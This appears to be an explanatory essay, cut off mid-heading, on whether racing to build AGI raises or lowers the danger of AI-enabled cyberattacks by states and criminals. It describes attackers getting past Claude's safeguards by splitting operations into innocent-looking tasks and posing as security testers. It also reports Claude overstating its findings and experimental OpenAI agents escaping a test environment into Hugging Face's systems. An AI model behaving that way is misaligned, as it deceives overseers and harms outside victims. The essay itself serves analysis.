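# Does building artificial general intelligence reduce or increase the danger from AI in hostile hands?

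## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. Hostile states and criminal groups already use AI to break into computers, defraud people and spread propaganda. Some supporters of building AGI argue that only stronger AI in more careful hands can keep these groups in check. Critics answer that the attempt to build it makes them more dangerous.

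Supporters of building AGI claim that if careful developers give up advanced AI, hostile states and criminals will dominate the future. Opponents claim that racing to build AGI creates and spreads the danger that the racers want to escape, and adds new dangers.

*Hostile use* means that a hostile state or criminal group uses AI short of AGI to do harm. People often raise two other fears alongside it. One is that a rival government might reach AGI first. The other is what researchers call *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. An argument that resolves one of these fears may not resolve the others. For example, securing the lead in AGI does not by itself stop a ransomware gang from using last year's model to lock up victims' files and demand payment.

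Cyberattacks are the best-documented hostile use of AI because the makers of AI models regularly publish reports on the attackers they catch. Examples include Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines *narrow AI* as AI "whose functions remain restricted to specific domains". A chess program and a filter that only sorts malicious software from harmless files are both examples. A *general-purpose model* handles many kinds of task, including some it was not trained for, though experts disagree about whether it matches people across nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can draft a letter, summarise a contract and find the bug in a program.

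Rendall and his co-authors use "AGI" to mean AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) imagines a crime syndicate whose AGI hacks, impersonates, spies on and blackmails thousands of victims at once, and keeps pace with the police while it designs new schemes. *Superintelligence* would go far beyond AGI. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Aguirre's bare minimum for superintelligence is a great many AGIs, each better than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating superbly.

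Aguirre also divides AGI into three properties that match its initials. *Autonomy* is independence of action, *generality* is breadth and adaptability, and *intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks. Existing systems tend to be strong in one or two. A chess engine is intelligent but not general, while a chatbot that waits for instructions has generality but little autonomy. Aguirre uses "full AGI" for a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts.

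The division is useful because an attacker can benefit from each property separately, long before anyone has all three. Generality lets one model write both the deceptive email and the malicious code. Intelligence helps find the flaw to exploit. Autonomy reduces the number of people an attack needs, but its value depends heavily on reliability. If a task has *n* steps and a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *pⁿ*. Aguirre points out that a twenty-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. At 90% per step the chance falls to roughly one in eight, and at 99% it rises to about four in five. These figures are not forecasts, because a real intruder can retry a failed step, but they show how a modest improvement per step can turn a system that usually fails at a long task into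 one that usually completes it.

People use "AGI" to mean different things. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than thirty governments and international organisations helped to guide, defines it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Aguirre notes that some writers use the word in a weak sense, for models of average human ability. He lists OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples, though newer models have long since overtaken both. He also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. So two people can both say "stop before AGI" and disagree about whether AI has already passed that point. The same ambiguity affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly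 all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened a good deal since, and a few scholars maintain that AGI has already arrived.

### Models, agents and flaws

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Zorz (2026) reported that December, in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, that two OpenAI frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had broken into a hardened simulation of a company network on their own. The designers had not deliberately built in a way to break in.

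An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer cannot take back the copies. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example.

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out many steps on its own with tools such as a browser or a command line. Claude Code is an agent for programmers. Given a goal, it reads the files, writes the changes and runs the result.

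A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, such as a login page that fails to check the password when the field is left blank. A *patch* is an update that removes the flaw, in this case by adding the missing check. A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google's analysts have found attackers using AI to compare a program's code before and after an update, work out what the update fixed, and write an attack on machines that still lack it.

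### Their narrow AI, our general AI

Most known attacks have used general-purpose models, so they don't fit a division between hostile groups with narrow AI and careful developers with general AI. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool, against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, fraud and biological misuse, and in every one people had tried to misuse the same family of general-purpose models. Khaama Press reports that Google's analysts found a framework called exploit_agent, which uses several models to find and exploit flaws without a human directing each step.

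The attackers in these cases use a general-purpose model for a narrow job. They wrap it in *scaffolding*, software that gives it a goal and tools and passes its output to the next stage, so that it does one thing over and over. Models built for attack may be an exception. In June 2026 Fadilpašić, in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*, reported a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that such models were only months away. Even these would probably begin as general-purpose models that someone had trained further on hacking, since that is the cheapest way to build them.

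Specialists also disagree about where to draw the line between narrow and general AI. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, reasoning that users can adapt such models to many other tasks in biology.

The word "mostly" calls for some caution because the companies that publish these reports sell general-purpose models and know most about their own customers. They could easily miss a criminal group that trained a small narrow system in private or ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The evidence shows that general-purpose models play a large part in AI-assisted attacks, but not what their share is.

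The blurred line between defenders' and attackers' AI complicates the case for both sides. Those who favour building AGI cannot assume that a general system would outclass whatever attackers have. Hostile users work with models closely related to the defenders', and sometimes with the same product, so any advantage depends on a lead in time or better access. Supporters of AGI also cannot treat attackers' AI as independent of their own efforts, because it often came from the companies pursuing AGI.

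Their opponents also lose the simple rule of keeping narrow tools and giving up general AI, because general-purpose models already exist. Some are on criminals' hard drives, and a decision to stop short of AGI would not remove them. A rule strict enough to cover those models would also cover the ones defenders use to look for flaws. Anyone who wants to stop somewhere therefore has to specify a level of capability or autonomy, because the word "general" doesn't identify one.

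### Five routes from AGI to hostile use

Trying to build AGI could change the danger from hostile use of AI in at least five ways. The two camps disagree about whether some of these increase or reduce the danger, and disagree only about the size of the effect for the others.

| Route | What happens | Sign for those who favour building AGI | Sign for their opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better defence | Stronger models find vulnerabilities, and developers patch them before attackers arrive | Lowers the danger, a lot | Lowers it somewhat; narrower tools could do much of the work |
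| Spread of capabilities | What frontier models can do reaches followers, open-weight models and thieves after a lag | Raises it slightly; others would get there anyway | Raises it |
| Less caution | Competitors cut testing and safety work to save time | Lowers it, if the careful side holds a lead it can spend on safety | Raises it |
| Attacks nobody ordered | AI agents break into systems while pursuing some other goal | Raises it slightly; better engineering can fix this | Raises it, more so as agents improve |
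| Rivals' reactions | Other states speed up, steal, sabotage or strike | Lowers it; a dominant lead deters or suppresses hostile AI | Raises it |

The third entry looks odd because one side thinks that hurrying can make developers more careful. This reasoning comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals can "cash in" part of its lead and devote the time to safety. Rendall and colleagues hold that a race between well-matched rivals uses up that time.

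In the fourth route, no hostile person gives the order, so it is not hostile use in the strict sense. It still belongs here because it harms the same people and occupies the same defenders. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's experimental agents got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A single tool can help both defenders and attackers. Bengio and colleagues observe that software for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors find and exploit them. Whether such a tool makes people safer overall depends on the *offence–defence balance*, meaning whether it helps attackers or defenders more. That balance can shift with circumstances outside the model, such as who gets the tool first and how quickly hospitals and small firms install updates.

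Every sign in the table also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose that a frontier company releases a model with a new talent for hacking, and criminals get hold of something similar a year later. If a rival would have produced the same thing six months after that without any help, the company's work has brought the danger forward by six months, but if the rival could only have done so by copying, the company's work accounts for all of the danger. Much of the disagreement over the second route is about which of these descriptions is true, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every recorded attack.

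### Four options

Talk of "building AGI" or "holding back" runs together at least four policies.

*Racing* means prioritizing speed in order to reach AGI before rivals do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to do this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the goal could instead be any AI powerful enough to give its holder a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the holder could impose its will on all rivals. They add that if AI turns out to give nobody such an advantage, there is much less to fear from losing the race.

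*Advancing with restrictions on access* means that developers keep improving their models but control who may use them. A company might give its best flaw-finding model to vetted security teams and withhold it from the public. Governments can also restrict the inputs to AI development, as the United States does with exports of advanced chips to China, although Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened those controls. A developer can restrict access to its models while still racing to improve them.

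*Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier development, alone or by agreement, without stopping it altogether. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for one form of pacing.

*Relinquishment* means deciding not to develop a technology at all. Aguirre's proposal to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence while keeping powerful AI tools would relinquish AGI but not AI as a whole. He allows that humanity might one day choose to build such systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. With that exception, relinquishment starts to look like pacing with a very distant end date.

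People often treat an argument against one of these policies as an argument for another. The warning that restraint hands the future to hostile groups applies most strongly when only careful developers give up building AGI. Even if the warning is right, it does not settle whether to race, restrict access or agree on a slowdown. Similarly, evidence that races make developers careless is a reason not to race, but it leaves open whether a developer should proceed at a measured speed and guard its models closely. Some positions combine policies, such as Aschenbrenner's plan to race first and then slow to a measured pace. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race but do not rest their case on a ban. They expect that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments had signed, and they see more promise in rivals sharing AI safety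 research.

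## What hostile states and criminals do with AI in cyberattacks

Most serious cyberattacks go through four stages. The attacker finds a target, gets in, moves through the network to whatever is valuable, and then steals data or holds it to ransom. Each stage used to take hours of skilled work, and a shortage of people who could do it limited how many attacks a group could run. AI models now do part of the work at every stage.

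### What AI adds at each stage

Attackers find targets by looking for exposed computers and gathering information about the people who run them. AI lets a small group examine far more systems at once, including unfamiliar ones. One criminal whom Anthropic caught misusing Claude had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

Attackers break into computer systems either by tricking somebody into giving up a password or by exploiting a vulnerability. AI helps with both, and it speeds up the search for *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched.

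A successful break-in usually gives the attacker one account or one machine. Experienced attackers used to have an advantage in getting from there to the valuable systems, because every network is different. A model can map the network, work out which stolen passwords open which systems, and keep notes so the operation can resume after a break. In many of Anthropic's recent cases, the criminals did not understand the networks they were in and left the details to the AI.

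Attackers often steal more data than a small team could read. AI can sort it and pick out whatever they could sell or use for spying or blackmail.

### Espionage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of state hackers using AI. It covers a Chinese operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

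The attackers' software split each operation into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also pretended to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

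If staff time is the only constraint, a team that does 20% of the work in each operation and leaves the rest to AI can run up to five times as many operations as it could without AI. If it does 10%, it can run up to ten times as many.

However, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account because the company published none of the internet addresses or code samples they would need.

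Anthropic's September 2026 report does include such traces, and the operations in it are more automated. A group with a Russian-speaking operator, GTG-20006, targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 sought military intelligence and drone technology, and it took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including mail from at least eight organisations. Security products caught some of its malicious software, but the group had prepared AI agents that rewrote whatever was flagged until it went undetected. Publishing a new detection used to slow spies down, and this kind of automation could take away much of that advantage. A person still made each decision about whom to target.

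Anthropic also describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, China. Two were university students. They targeted about fifty organisations and kept AI agents searching for flaws in security products while they were away from their desks. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its automated tools probed foreign governments widely, but the operators focused their hands-on work on victims inside China.

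The Iranian case is closer to surveillance than to breaking into networks. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Iranian actors used Claude to build and deploy a malicious Firefox extension that collected information about its users.

Google analysts who track misuse of the company's Gemini models have seen similar automation in the exploit_agent framework and in attacks built from new software patches.

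### Extortion

Criminals were using AI agents by the summer of 2025. That August, Anthropic described a large extortion operation that relied on Claude Code. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

The September 2026 report gives more detail on suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens from more than forty companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions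 of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. One of the criminals left his server's address and several passwords exposed.

Another criminal, a Russian speaker, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and their suppliers, and got into at least 14 of them.

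Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they probably overstate how capable the average person who misuses AI is. None of the attackers in the cyber cases used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have kept them out, or they may have found the weaker models good enough.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and automates an intrusion from scouting to theft. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reported that both criminals and states were using it. The FBI found that some intrusions had reached administrator-level access in under three hours. Attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

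The FBI alert, as reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers to "attempted sign-ins" at more than 2,250 organisations that depended on one backup service. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes the same event as access to those organisations, which would be much more serious. The security company CrowdStrike has linked ARTEX to about 140 breaches in 11 days by a Chinese group, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. That is far more than GTG-1002 achieved, although CrowdStrike and Anthropic may not count breaches in the same way.

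Three governments or public bodies also disclosed attacks that autumn. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) lets readers distinguish the intrusions from the interruptions around them.

| Victim | Attack that officials link to AI tools | Interruption to services |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | An attack first detected on 22 October | The Commission shut down several applications and restored most by 19 November |
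| Canadian government | Unauthorised activity over several weeks, including a breach of the export-permit system discovered on 25 November | Officials took the permit system down for a few days and warned of precautionary shutdowns while they installed patches |
| UK welfare and pensions department | An attack in late November | The attack forced some services offline |

A government website that went offline in those weeks was therefore not necessarily under attack. Canada did not name the attackers, say whether they had stolen anything, or link its case to the other two. Its defence minister confirmed that his department was among the targets but would not say whether a state was responsible, according to Juno News' *Canadian government besieged by a barrage of cyberattacks*. Officials have said that the attackers used AI tools but have not shown that the attacks would have failed without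 those tools.

The FBI has since started Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help companies cope with faster attacks. Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, describes it as a six-step programme.

### What the strongest models can do in tests

Records of real attacks mostly show what people have done with models that have safeguards. To find out what models could do without safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone.

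One of these tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts.

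Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 65% for the true success rate, and six give 26 to 88%, so chance could explain some of the improvement. The network also had no defenders, and the test did not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks, which would make it about 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would make the horizon nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

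These estimates rest on little data for the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so AISI can no longer tell where the models' limit lies. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process in each task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus uses a 50% reliability threshold and AISI uses 80%, so their results agree only roughly, but both suggest doubling within half a year.

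Two OpenAI models broke into AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, which was hardened and so is less open to the objection that The Last Ones was too easy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

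The models had some advantages in the test. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could also have done better with a larger budget or a human guide. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

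Another set of tests gives some support to his point about evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. In these tests, it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at evading detection, where it scored 52% against Sol's 51%.

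### Faster attacks, but how many more?

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mainly sped up and scaled known methods, and that its effect on the frequency of attacks was unknown.

Later evidence supports the claim about methods. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September report depended on a wholly new technique, and the Canadian government made a similar observation about the attacks it had seen. Some attackers found new flaws with AI's help, but finding and exploiting a flaw is an old method. Speed still matters a great deal, because a company that takes a week to install a patch may have been safe enough when attackers needed a month to exploit the flaw, but is exposed when they need only a day.

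How often attackers use AI is harder to establish. Many victims do not disclose attacks, and investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the code they find. Reported attacks could also rise because detection has improved. The incidents of autumn 2026 make a real increase more likely, but a series of prominent cases is not enough to estimate a rate. The tests cannot provide one either, because they measure what a model can do, not how often people use it for harm.

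### How states and criminals differ

Anthropic argues that AI has given criminals access to capabilities that only states used to have, and that the two now differ mainly in intent. It also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users now differed from low-risk users in how well they organised AI into a working operation rather than in technical skill.

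States and criminals still differ in money and patience. A state can fund years of spying that earns no money. GTG-20006 spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a single drone vision system, and GTG-1002 appears to have passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. Criminals need income, so they tend to leave a difficult target for an easier one. The ShinyHunters affiliates often went straight for customer databases, and in one case began bulk theft only hours after first gaining access.

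States and criminals differ most in their ability to train models. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a research staff and a lot of electricity. A large state can pay for these or call on its own companies. Criminals use models that other people have trained. ARTEX connects to outside models rather than containing its own, and several of the groups Anthropic caught were using AI accounts stolen from their victims. If companies shut out all hostile users, a state could eventually build a substitute, but a criminal gang would have to steal access again or fall back on open-weight models. AISI found that these were six to ten months behind on cyber tests in 2025, and the gap has narrowed since.

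### Three scenarios

**State espionage.** Suppose an intelligence service wants to read the mail of every ministry in a neighbouring country for several years. It is short of skilled operators, people to check what the AI reports, and ways to stay hidden. More capable AI would ease the first two shortages. More reliable models would need less checking, which lowers *h* and lets the same staff cover more ministries. There is less evidence that AI would help the service stay hidden. The best available tests show little progress in evasion, and no cyber range exercise has yet tested the strongest models against an alert human team. Better AI would therefore probably let the service break into many more weakly defended ministries before it gave dependable long-term access to the best defended ones.

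In **mass ransomware**, a gang tries to lock the files of thousands of small firms. An attack is profitable on average if the chance of payment multiplied by the average payment is greater than the cost of the attempt. Suppose that one attempt in fifty brings in $10,000, an average of $200 per attempt. The gang loses money if each attempt takes $500 of skilled labour, but makes money if AI cuts the cost to $50. Anthropic expects AI to lower costs in this way while payoffs stay roughly constant, making it profitable to attack many targets that were not worth attacking before.

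More capable AI could remove most of the labour limit and also raise *p*, but it would help gangs less with collecting money. Firms with good backups can refuse to pay, and gangs still have to launder what they receive while the police look for them. In the cases Anthropic has seen, people still decide how to turn stolen data into money. A gang could automate the bargaining, but a victim with no money still could not pay. Better AI removes more of what holds attackers back in this scenario than in the other two.

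**An attack on infrastructure.** To cut off a city's electricity or water, an attacker has to get through an ordinary office network and then control industrial equipment, which varies from plant to plant and often has separate safety systems. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates such an attack, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as having seven steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part and could not finish. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts in May. This suggests that the need for rare expertise is shrinking, at least where nobody is defending the plant. A real case also hints at this. Criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes.

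Better AI would not by itself get past a manual override or a safety valve that no computer controls. It also has little effect on motive. States hold back partly because the victim may retaliate, and most criminals would rather be paid than cause a blackout that prompts a national investigation. These restraints are weakest for a state already at war or a group that wants destruction for its own sake. Such groups have usually lacked the expertise to carry out these attacks, and that is the limit more capable AI is most likely to remove.

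## The argument that restraint hands AI to hostile states and criminals

If better AI removes so many of the limits on attackers, giving up its development might look like the obvious response. Supporters of building AGI answer that this would leave the strongest AI with the worst people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever the careful developers decide.
2. The developers who would stop are the more careful ones.
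3. Those who would carry on include hostile states and criminals.
4. Nobody could resist their AI without AI that is equal or better.
5. So if the careful developers stop, the danger rises.

The four premises are all empirical, although the second also needs a judgement about what counts as careful.

The first premise is a forecast of what other developers would do if the leaders stopped. One of the many developers that might continue is the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes a scientist there who puts its model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A deal between the United States and China would not automatically cover the institute. But staying six months behind a leader is easier than advancing alone, so the premise needs evidence of what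 followers could do without a leader to follow.

The third premise is well supported if "carry on" means using AI, but much less so if it means developing AI. The fourth is the least settled, and the newsletter Noahpinion treats it as an open question. If AI can find and patch every flaw before an attack, hacking will matter less in war. But if the best model can break into anything a weaker one defends, the balance of power could shift decisively.

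Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because careful developers who continue may also add to the danger through leaks, accidents and the alarm they cause in rival states. Stopping increases the total danger only if their work would prevent more harm than it causes, and none of the premises covers that comparison.

### Joy and Kurzweil

The argument is older than today's AI. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). He feared that all three would produce things that could copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do enormous harm. He called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

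Joy wanted to stop development partly because he feared the technology would fall into hostile hands. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so a country that develops them may end up arming terrorists. Joy and his critics both expected hostile groups to want the technology, but they disagreed about whether those groups would get it without help.

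The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning broad fields would only drive the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. This would give people such as terrorists "a monopoly on deadly expertise". He also thought a ban on nanotechnology was unworkable because the field consisted of many separate efforts to make things smaller, with no central project to close.

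Kurzweil aimed the original version of this argument at bans on whole fields, and he accepted bans on particular dangerous designs. He favoured what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a test case. Defences had grown up alongside viruses, which people had once feared would destroy computer networks, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers and networks. To the objection that viruses rarely kill anyone, he replied that this makes people readier to release them and everyone else more relaxed about stopping them, so a deadly threat would meet a far stronger response. His example shows that defenders can keep up when attacks are small and they can learn from each one, but it is less reassuring about a technology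 whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe.

His argument that work would go underground also applies to some technologies better than others. A few people might design a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory, but training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. A ban would therefore not give terrorists a monopoly on frontier AI today. It might later if, as Rendall and his co-authors expect, better algorithms eventually let people build such systems on common hardware.

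In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2015 survey, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy considered proposals to relinquish or outlaw AGI. They thought neither was likely to work, partly because they knew of no comparably general technology that people had given up for good.

### From terrorists to China

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner focused on the threat from a rival government rather than from terrorists, as Kurzweil had. He argued that the United States had to build superintelligence first, because he expected it to bring a very large military advantage, and had to keep the essential data centres out of dictators' reach. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like AGI programme. The physicist Max Tegmark answered that "an AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and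 Recklessness vs Superintelligence*.

AI executives and investors promoted the same argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025 and took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the next day. In it, he told the new president that America must win "the AI War". In an earlier essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Both men stood to gain from rapid development, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to look for independent evidence about what China is doing.

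By July 2025 the argument had become US government policy. David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's AI czar, justified that month's AI Action Plan by saying that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. That November an executive order compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Sacks estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

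Sacks has also compared restraint to the decisions of Ming China, which sent great fleets as far as East Africa in the early 1400s and then ended the voyages in 1433. Europeans built the ocean trade routes instead, and four centuries later British steamships defeated Chinese war junks. *The Ming Mistake*, a newsletter essay that endorses the comparison, concedes that historians disagree about how much of this outcome the Ming bans explain. The example shows the harm that giving up a field for good can do, but it has little bearing on a slowdown of a year or two, because the Ming could have reversed a pause that short long before the steamships came.

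On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. When a reporter asked President Trump about the idea the next day, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). A day later he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. In Britain, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

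Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He and Trump share that premise but disagree about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts think both American camps want to contain China. China's foreign ministry accused the companies of fearmongering.

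### Can a country lose the lead for good?

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, published on 17 September, the *Washington Post* columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) makes an urgent version of this argument. He points out that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more of them. He argues that AI is different because each generation helps to build the next, so a country with better AI improves it faster. He quotes Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons, as saying that a country that falls behind might never be able to catch up.

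This mechanism is plausible, but it does not by itself produce a permanent lead. Suppose two countries' AI improves at a speed that depends only on how good it already is. The follower then reaches each stage a fixed number of months after the leader. If capability doubles every six months and the follower is six months behind, the leader's AI is always twice as good. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay leaves the leader's AI 64 times as good, but the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader did.

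A six-month lead becomes permanent only if something else happens in that time. The leader might use its advantage to cripple the follower, or it might pull away anyway because it has more chips and engineers. The follower might also steal the leader's model. Soviet spies helped end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting, decisive advantage at all.

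The argument also has to show that a country leading in AI would dominate others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and why a small advantage in frontier models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Thiessen could reply that self-improving AI would soon outweigh all three. Bauschard says that in that case it is not obvious that the country that built the AI would still control it.

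### States that can reach the frontier

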